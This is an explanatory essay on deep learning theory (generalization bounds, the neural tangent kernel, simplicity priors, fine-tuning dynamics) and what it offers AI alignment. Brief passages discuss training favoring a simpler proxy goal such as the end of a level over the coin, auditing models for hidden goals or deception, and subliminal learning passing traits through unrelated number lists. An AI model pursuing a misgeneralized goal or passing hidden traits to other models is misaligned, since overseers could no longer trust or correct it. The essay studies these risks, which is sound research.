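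LawrenceC, a LessWrong writer, argued in 2026 that these results had ended a research program. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* discusses the result from Zhang and colleagues, and *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* discusses the one from Nagarajan and Kolter. Soon afterward, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC expressed more hope for the mean-field limit and Greg Yang's work on scaling, but still called both results "genuinely damning for the older PAC-Bayes / uniform-convergence approaches".

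That is too strong for PAC-Bayes. A commenter objected that a standard textbook from 2014 already covered PAC-Bayes and related methods, which avoid Zhang and colleagues' result because they don't penalize a class merely for being large. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument does extend to many PAC-Bayes bounds, which LawrenceC notes they proved to be no tighter than some uniform convergence bound. On their group's blog, Locus Lab (2019), they observed that the small bounds known at the time held only for networks with random noise in the weights, some of them also compressed. That fits their account of the spheres, since noise and compression could plausibly smooth away the bulges. The non-vacuous bounds remain valid, but they often apply to a simpler version of the network people use.

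Wilson, a co-author of the CIFAR-10 bound and of Finzi and colleagues' work, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". One of Wilson's examples is a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each higher power of x. It fits smooth data using mostly low powers and generalizes reasonably well, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. So a model that can memorize any data can still generalize if it is biased toward some functions over others, and a PAC-Bayes prior expresses such a bias.

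The remaining dispute is over where a good prior comes from. The bound is valid for any prior fixed in advance, but it is tight only if the prior happens to favor functions that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that these bounds explain generalization only with a further assumption about the world. Lotfi and colleagues, for instance, appeal to the structure in real datasets. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they show language models to be compressible without explaining why. A tight bound does show that a network's success on new data is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't explain why a network that fits real data should also be compressible.

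### Simple in what sense?

A common answer is that networks favor simple functions and that real data are simple too. This depends on how simplicity is measured, and one measure, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program for a function), varies with the programming language. Wilson replies that switching languages adds at most the length of a translator, perhaps a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. That is a good answer for language models but not for CIFAR-10, where a single kilobyte would add about 0.24 to the simple compression bound.

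The 2019 post mentions simplicity only in terms of description length and a measure by Yang and Salman based on the eigenvalues of the NTK. They considered inputs made of bits, each +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of a subset of the bits. The parities are eigenfunctions of the NTK, so gradient descent in the infinite-width limit learns each parity at a rate set by its eigenvalue. By this measure, a function is simple if it consists mainly of parities with large eigenvalues. According to the post, the measure tracked how well networks generalized.

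The ReLU network with one hidden layer from the previous sections shows how this differs from program length. For the 16 possible inputs of four bits, scaled to length 1, the eigenvalue is 4.00 for a single bit, 1.36 for a product of two bits and 0.37 for the product of all four. It is zero for a product of three bits because this network has no biases. The network therefore learns the four-bit parity about eleven times more slowly than a single bit, although one line of code can compute the parity of any number of bits. Flipping any bit reverses the parity, so the inputs that the kernel treats as most similar always have opposite parities.

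### Do random weights favor simple functions?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) claimed that the preference for simple functions is present before training. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They used yes-or-no tasks and defined a function as a network's list of answers on a test set. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function came up. They then estimated the probability that random weights that fit the training set would give the same function.

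The two probabilities agreed closely for several architectures, on data including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and movie reviews. The probability under random weights varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most likely functions had low error and low complexity. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias toward such functions. If so, the probabilities under random weights would also supply the prior that a PAC-Bayes bound needs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a PAC-Bayes bound that is lower when random weights are more likely to fit the training set.

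In the comments on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, interstice objected that the proof behind this work shows only that every function with a large volume, meaning a large share of the possible weights, is simple. This holds for almost any learning system, even one that can learn only linear functions, because one can describe a function of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, given a description of the system. A real simplicity prior also needs the converse, that every simple function has a large volume. Solomonoff induction has this property, which is why it can match any computable predictor after a limited number of mistakes.

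Parity suggests that some networks give low prior probability to some simple functions. In the four-bit example, each single bit accounts for 12.5% of the variance of the untrained network's random function, while the parity of all four bits accounts for 0.24%. A commenter proposed that wide networks have a prior that favors simple functions but gives little weight to some important classes of them, and interstice agreed.

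Interstice also doubted that Mingard and colleagues' result would extend to harder tasks, because sampling random weights in a very wide network amounts to Gaussian process regression, which can't learn features. Mingard and colleagues' experiments used fairly wide networks and easy tasks, and estimated the random-weight probabilities with Gaussian processes, so they don't settle the question. Wilson cites two later results in favor of a built-in bias. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models tend to produce sequences of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. Neither result shows that all simple functions have a large volume.

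Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures simplicity by the geometry of the loss. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum scales roughly as ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight w, λ is 1/2 if the loss is w² and 1/4 if it is w⁴, which is flatter near its minimum. With N examples, Bayesian inference favors solutions for which N times the loss plus λ ln N is small. Among solutions that fit equally well, it therefore favors those with a small λ, however many weights the network has.

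Commenters on LawrenceC's later post disagreed about how much this explains. Some objected that the theory describes Bayesian inference rather than SGD, and that it shows that networks strongly favor some solutions but not that those solutions are the right ones. Its main formulas also become exact only as the number of examples grows, whereas the puzzle concerns networks with more weights than examples. A defender replied that such approximations often work well at finite sizes, and expected that these volumes would explain much of what SGD does, but said that this still had to be shown.

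## What the theory has offered AI alignment

In 2019, interstice wrote that theoretical research on neural networks was "not yet directly useful for alignment" but argued that it could be useful in the long run. If developers build artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly capable as people) out of neural networks, they will need to know which functions these networks tend to learn, both to choose a class of models and to monitor what a model is learning. Interstice thought this knowledge could also improve transparency methods, which examine the inside of a network to find out what it has learned, and would probably be essential for schemes such as iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a person with several AI assistants answers questions too hard for either alone, developers train a new system to imitate the answers, and the cycle repeats. Each round depends on the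 new system generalizing as intended.

Some people think neural networks are too insecure to use in building aligned AI at all, a view interstice tentatively attributed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Interstice argued that they should study networks anyway, because almost no proposed AI techniques work very well, and one that does is valuable evidence. Researchers could find out what makes networks succeed and then try to build the same factors into a more transparent kind of model. This seemed much easier to interstice than inventing one from pure thought.

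This assumes that what makes networks work can be separated from what makes them opaque, which may not be true. Simon and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to write down a function that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, and that people invented deep learning because of this difficulty. A transparent replacement would have to represent such functions too.

Interstice was less sure what alignment researchers should do. Academia and industry were already interested in the subject and good at it, but much remained to be done, and a few more people might help. Interstice thought alignment researchers should at least follow the field.

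Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, made a similar case the same month in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019). Double descent is a pattern in which test error rises as a network becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows further. Hubinger explained that a network at the threshold has perhaps one way to fit the data, while a larger one has many, and the inductive bias of training leads to a good one. But a bias toward simplicity could be dangerous. Training might favor programs that search for ways to achieve a goal, because such a program can be a compact way to perform well on many tasks. It might also favor a simple goal that matches the intended one only on the training data.

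Rohin Shah agreed that networks have strong inductive biases but expected them to matter less in powerful systems, because those systems would have more data than they could fully fit. But more data doesn't help if all of it is consistent with both the intended goal and a simpler one.

### The coin and the place

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* opens with an example of this problem. An agent learns to play a video game in which it must reach a coin, and during training the coin is always at the end of the level. If the coin is then moved, the agent might go to the coin or to the end of the level. Both goals fit the training data, so which one the agent learns depends on the inductive bias.

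The post gives a general recipe for such questions. Suppose each goal implies particular outputs on the new inputs. For each goal, let y list the training outputs followed by the outputs it implies, and let Θ be the matrix of kernel values between all these inputs. If one treats the NTK as the covariance of a Gaussian process, the log probability density of y is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀΘ⁻¹y + constant = −½ Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)² / λᵢ + constant,

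where vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors (of length 1) and eigenvalues of Θ. A goal gets a low density if its outputs have large components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which are also the components that gradient descent learns slowly. The recipe predicts that the network will follow the goal with the highest density.

The post does not apply this to the coin, but a toy version is easy to work out with the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel from earlier. Suppose the agent sees only two numbers. The first is 0.6 if the coin is on the right and −0.6 if it is on the left. The second is 0.8 if the level ends on the right and −0.8 if it ends on the left. The agent should output +1 to go right and −1 to go left. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the examples are (0.6, 0.8) with output +1 and (−0.6, −0.8) with output −1.

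If the coin is instead on the right and the end of the level is on the left, the input is (0.6, −0.8). The kernel value between this input and the first example is 0.076, and with the second it is 0.636. Kernel regression predicts (0.076 − 0.636)/2 = −0.28, so the agent leans left, toward the end of the level. The density for −1 is about 1.37 times the density for +1. With the input (0.8, −0.6) the agent would lean toward the coin, and with two numbers of equal size there would be a tie. In this example, the prediction depends on which cue is more prominent in the input.

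In a real game, the input is an array of pixels, and no single number stands for the coin. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives a similar reason for concluding that we can learn "not too much" about alignment from the theory. The eigenvectors in its experiment were mostly sine waves, which are hard to use to express questions such as whether a network is deceptive. A commenter explained that sine waves typically come from a symmetry in the inputs, which in the experiment were evenly spaced along a line. Other data could therefore give other eigenvectors, but these might not correspond to human concepts either. The post suggests a more modest use of the theory, checking whether the kernel treats a picture of a lion in snow as more similar to a husky in snow or to a lion in grass.

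An attempt to apply the recipe to a much simpler problem also failed. In the comments, one of the writers described training a small ReLU network on five points and then using the kernel to score possible outputs at new inputs. At one input, the score peaked at an output of about 3, although the trained network had no spike there. At another, the best-scoring value was on the wrong side of the curve. The writer suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a mistake in the code. For a single new input, the most probable output under a Gaussian process is exactly the kernel regression prediction, so a sufficiently wide network should have agreed with a correct calculation. Even a working version would not apply directly to the game, because the recipe assumes a fixed set of examples, whereas a game-playing agent's actions affect which data it learns from.

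### Looking for features with the empirical NTK

The empirical NTK uses the same inner products of gradients as the infinite-width kernel, but computes them in a finite network after training. These gradients depend on the trained weights, so the empirical NTK can reflect learned features, which the infinite-width kernel cannot.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) applies the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a network's outputs. An eigenvector of the kernel on a dataset assigns one number to each example. If an eigenvector gives high numbers to passages where the next word is a verb and low numbers to the rest, it may correspond to a feature that the network uses. Lin tested whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues matched features known in advance.

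The first test was addition modulo 29, which works like adding hours on a 29-hour clock. Lin trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on 70% of the possible pairs a and b. The network first fitted the training pairs while getting every test pair wrong, then quickly reached 100% accuracy on the test pairs, a delayed jump called grokking. Earlier work had shown that such a network solves the problem by computing sine and cosine waves in a and in b in its first layer, then combining them into waves in a + b and a − b in its second. Each of these four families (a, b, a + b and a − b) contains 28 waves, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies.

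The largest eigenvalues formed two distinct blocks of 56, the size of two families. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.54 for the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

The first block was already present before training because of how the inputs were encoded, so it isn't evidence of learning. The second block barely matched the waves in a + b at the start of training, and the match improved fastest around the beginning of grokking. Lin also tested a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models), which uses only a few frequencies that vary between training runs. In the run Lin reported, the leading eigenvectors in several layers matched waves at the two frequencies the network had learned, scoring at least 3.86 out of 4.

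Lin ran the last test on Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights. Lin took 1,024 short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and labeled each by the grammar of the next word. Lin compared the top 25 eigenvectors from each of the model's 18 layers with the same number of directions from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most. For each grammatical feature, Lin chose the best direction on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

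| Feature of the next word | Best empirical NTK direction | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The empirical NTK did better on 13 of 14 features, all except the third person, though often by only a few points. Lin did not compare the empirical NTK with sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding features, because the dataset was probably too small to train one.

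This is the most direct support so far for interstice's hope that the theory would help with transparency, but the support is loose. These networks are not in the lazy regime, so the theory doesn't predict that the method should work, and Lin calls the idea a conjecture motivated by the theory. The results are also correlational, since Lin did not show that changing a network along one of these directions changes its behavior. Grammar is an easy target because the labels are known beforehand, whereas someone auditing a model for hidden goals would have to interpret the directions without such labels. Lin suggests that the method might eventually show when a network acquires particular features during training, which is close to the monitoring that interstice had in mind.

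### Is fine-tuning nearly linear?

Developers usually adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. The weights often change little, so a linear approximation around the pretrained weights might describe the process well. The NTK for this approximation is computed from the pretrained network and already reflects what the network learned, so interstice's objection that the NTK can't benefit from pretraining doesn't apply.

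*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. It turned 14 language tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label, into fill-in-the-blank problems. For a film review, the model might have to complete "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". Regression with the empirical NTK consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On one sentiment task with 64 examples per label, it scored 89.2%, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning.

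They also checked whether the linear approximation held and whether the kernel stayed about the same, because good accuracy alone doesn't show that fine-tuning is linear. Eight tasks passed, but the thresholds were generous. The linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel had to be below 2, so a task could pass even if every entry doubled.

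The prompt mattered a great deal. For classifying questions by type, the prompt was just a colon, and the kernel scored 77.8% against 93.2% for fine-tuning. The accompanying theorem suggests why, since it assumes that, with the right prompt, the pretrained network would already solve the task perfectly in the infinite-width limit, leaving fine-tuning little to change. The approximation is therefore least likely to hold when training teaches a model something really new, which is also when a prediction would be most useful for safety.

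Malladi and colleagues also used the kernel to explain LoRA, a popular method that trains two small matrices in place of each full weight matrix. One of the two starts random and the other starts at zero, so LoRA's gradients are random projections of the full ones. Such projections roughly preserve inner products, and therefore the kernel. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights makes fine-tuning equivalent to learning with the NTK.

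In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) studied how a single training step on one example changes a model's answers to other prompts. To first order, the formula for this change is much the same as in the NTK derivation, with the empirical NTK as the kernel. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), they checked a weaker condition than a fixed kernel, namely that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. They used this framework to suggest why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts from the answer to another.

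Ren and Sutherland also explain a problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If it runs for too long on answers that the model did not write itself, even the preferred answers can become less likely. For example, suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and a training step pushes down the third. The gradient lowers the third word's score and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 81%, 18% and 1%. The second word becomes less likely even though its score rose, because the first word's score rose more. They call this shift of probability toward the most likely word the squeezing effect.

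Another fine-tuning result also relies on small gradient steps. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists, also came to favor owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

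Their theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights and each take one sufficiently small gradient step. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of output gradients on the student's training inputs. To first order, the teacher's outputs on those inputs differ from the student's by JΔ. With a squared-error loss, imitating them moves the student's weights in the direction Jᵀ(JΔ), whose inner product with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the inner product is positive, a small enough step also lowers the loss that the teacher was trained on. The argument uses the same kind of linear approximation as the NTK, but it needs neither a very wide network nor a fixed kernel. It doesn't guarantee that a trait will survive thousands of steps, and the evidence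 for that comes from the experiments. The result means that removing suspicious content from a model's outputs may not make them safe for training a related model.

### The 2026 argument over a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues argue that these and other results are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe training much as physics describes motion, predicting broad statistics of a network instead of following every weight. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, the infinite-width limits, and scaling laws, which are simple formulas relating a model's loss to its size, data and computation. They also cite signs that different networks learn similar internal representations.

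Simon and colleagues give two main reasons to expect theory to help with AI safety. One is that governments will probably need to regulate AI, and it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. The other is that theory could give mechanistic interpretability a firmer basis. Interpretability researchers often assume, for example, that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity. A theory of training might show when this is true and explain how such features form. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behavior to psychology. They also respond to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They argue that theory is already useful, and that for a time breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone. They add that some human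 oversight of AI will be necessary, and that a theory people can follow would help with it.

LawrenceC's *Quick Paper Review* found the case for some theory stronger than the case that it would be useful or broad. The review calls the reply about AI the weakest in the paper and says that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that were already known. It also argues that the theory doesn't aim to uncover the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it couldn't be a rigorous auditing tool. This bears directly on interstice's main argument, because monitoring a model means finding out what it has learned. Simon and colleagues don't claim that their theory could do this alone, so their case for safety depends heavily on interpretability.

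A commenter took the theory's lack of connection to leading language models as a sign that researchers should study the structure of the data instead. LawrenceC replied that generalization also depends on the learner's inductive bias, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC partly took back the criticism. LawrenceC had been pessimistic largely because the field seemed to have no coherent tradition with concrete successes, and Greg Yang's work on scaling seemed to be one brilliant person's achievement. On rereading, LawrenceC saw that Yang's work built on earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks, and concluded that this tradition had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. LawrenceC now planned to recommend the tradition to mathematically inclined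 newcomers, but still considered a theory of why networks generalize and which features they learn "far from established".

The clearest practical success of that tradition is a method for transferring training settings from small models to large ones. It makes large models cheaper to develop but doesn't show what they will learn. One commenter who had read up on the method saw nothing in it that could lead to a deep understanding of safety. LawrenceC agreed that by itself it wasn't relevant to safety, except perhaps by discouraging people from using the NTK as their model of a neural network, which they probably weren't doing anyway.
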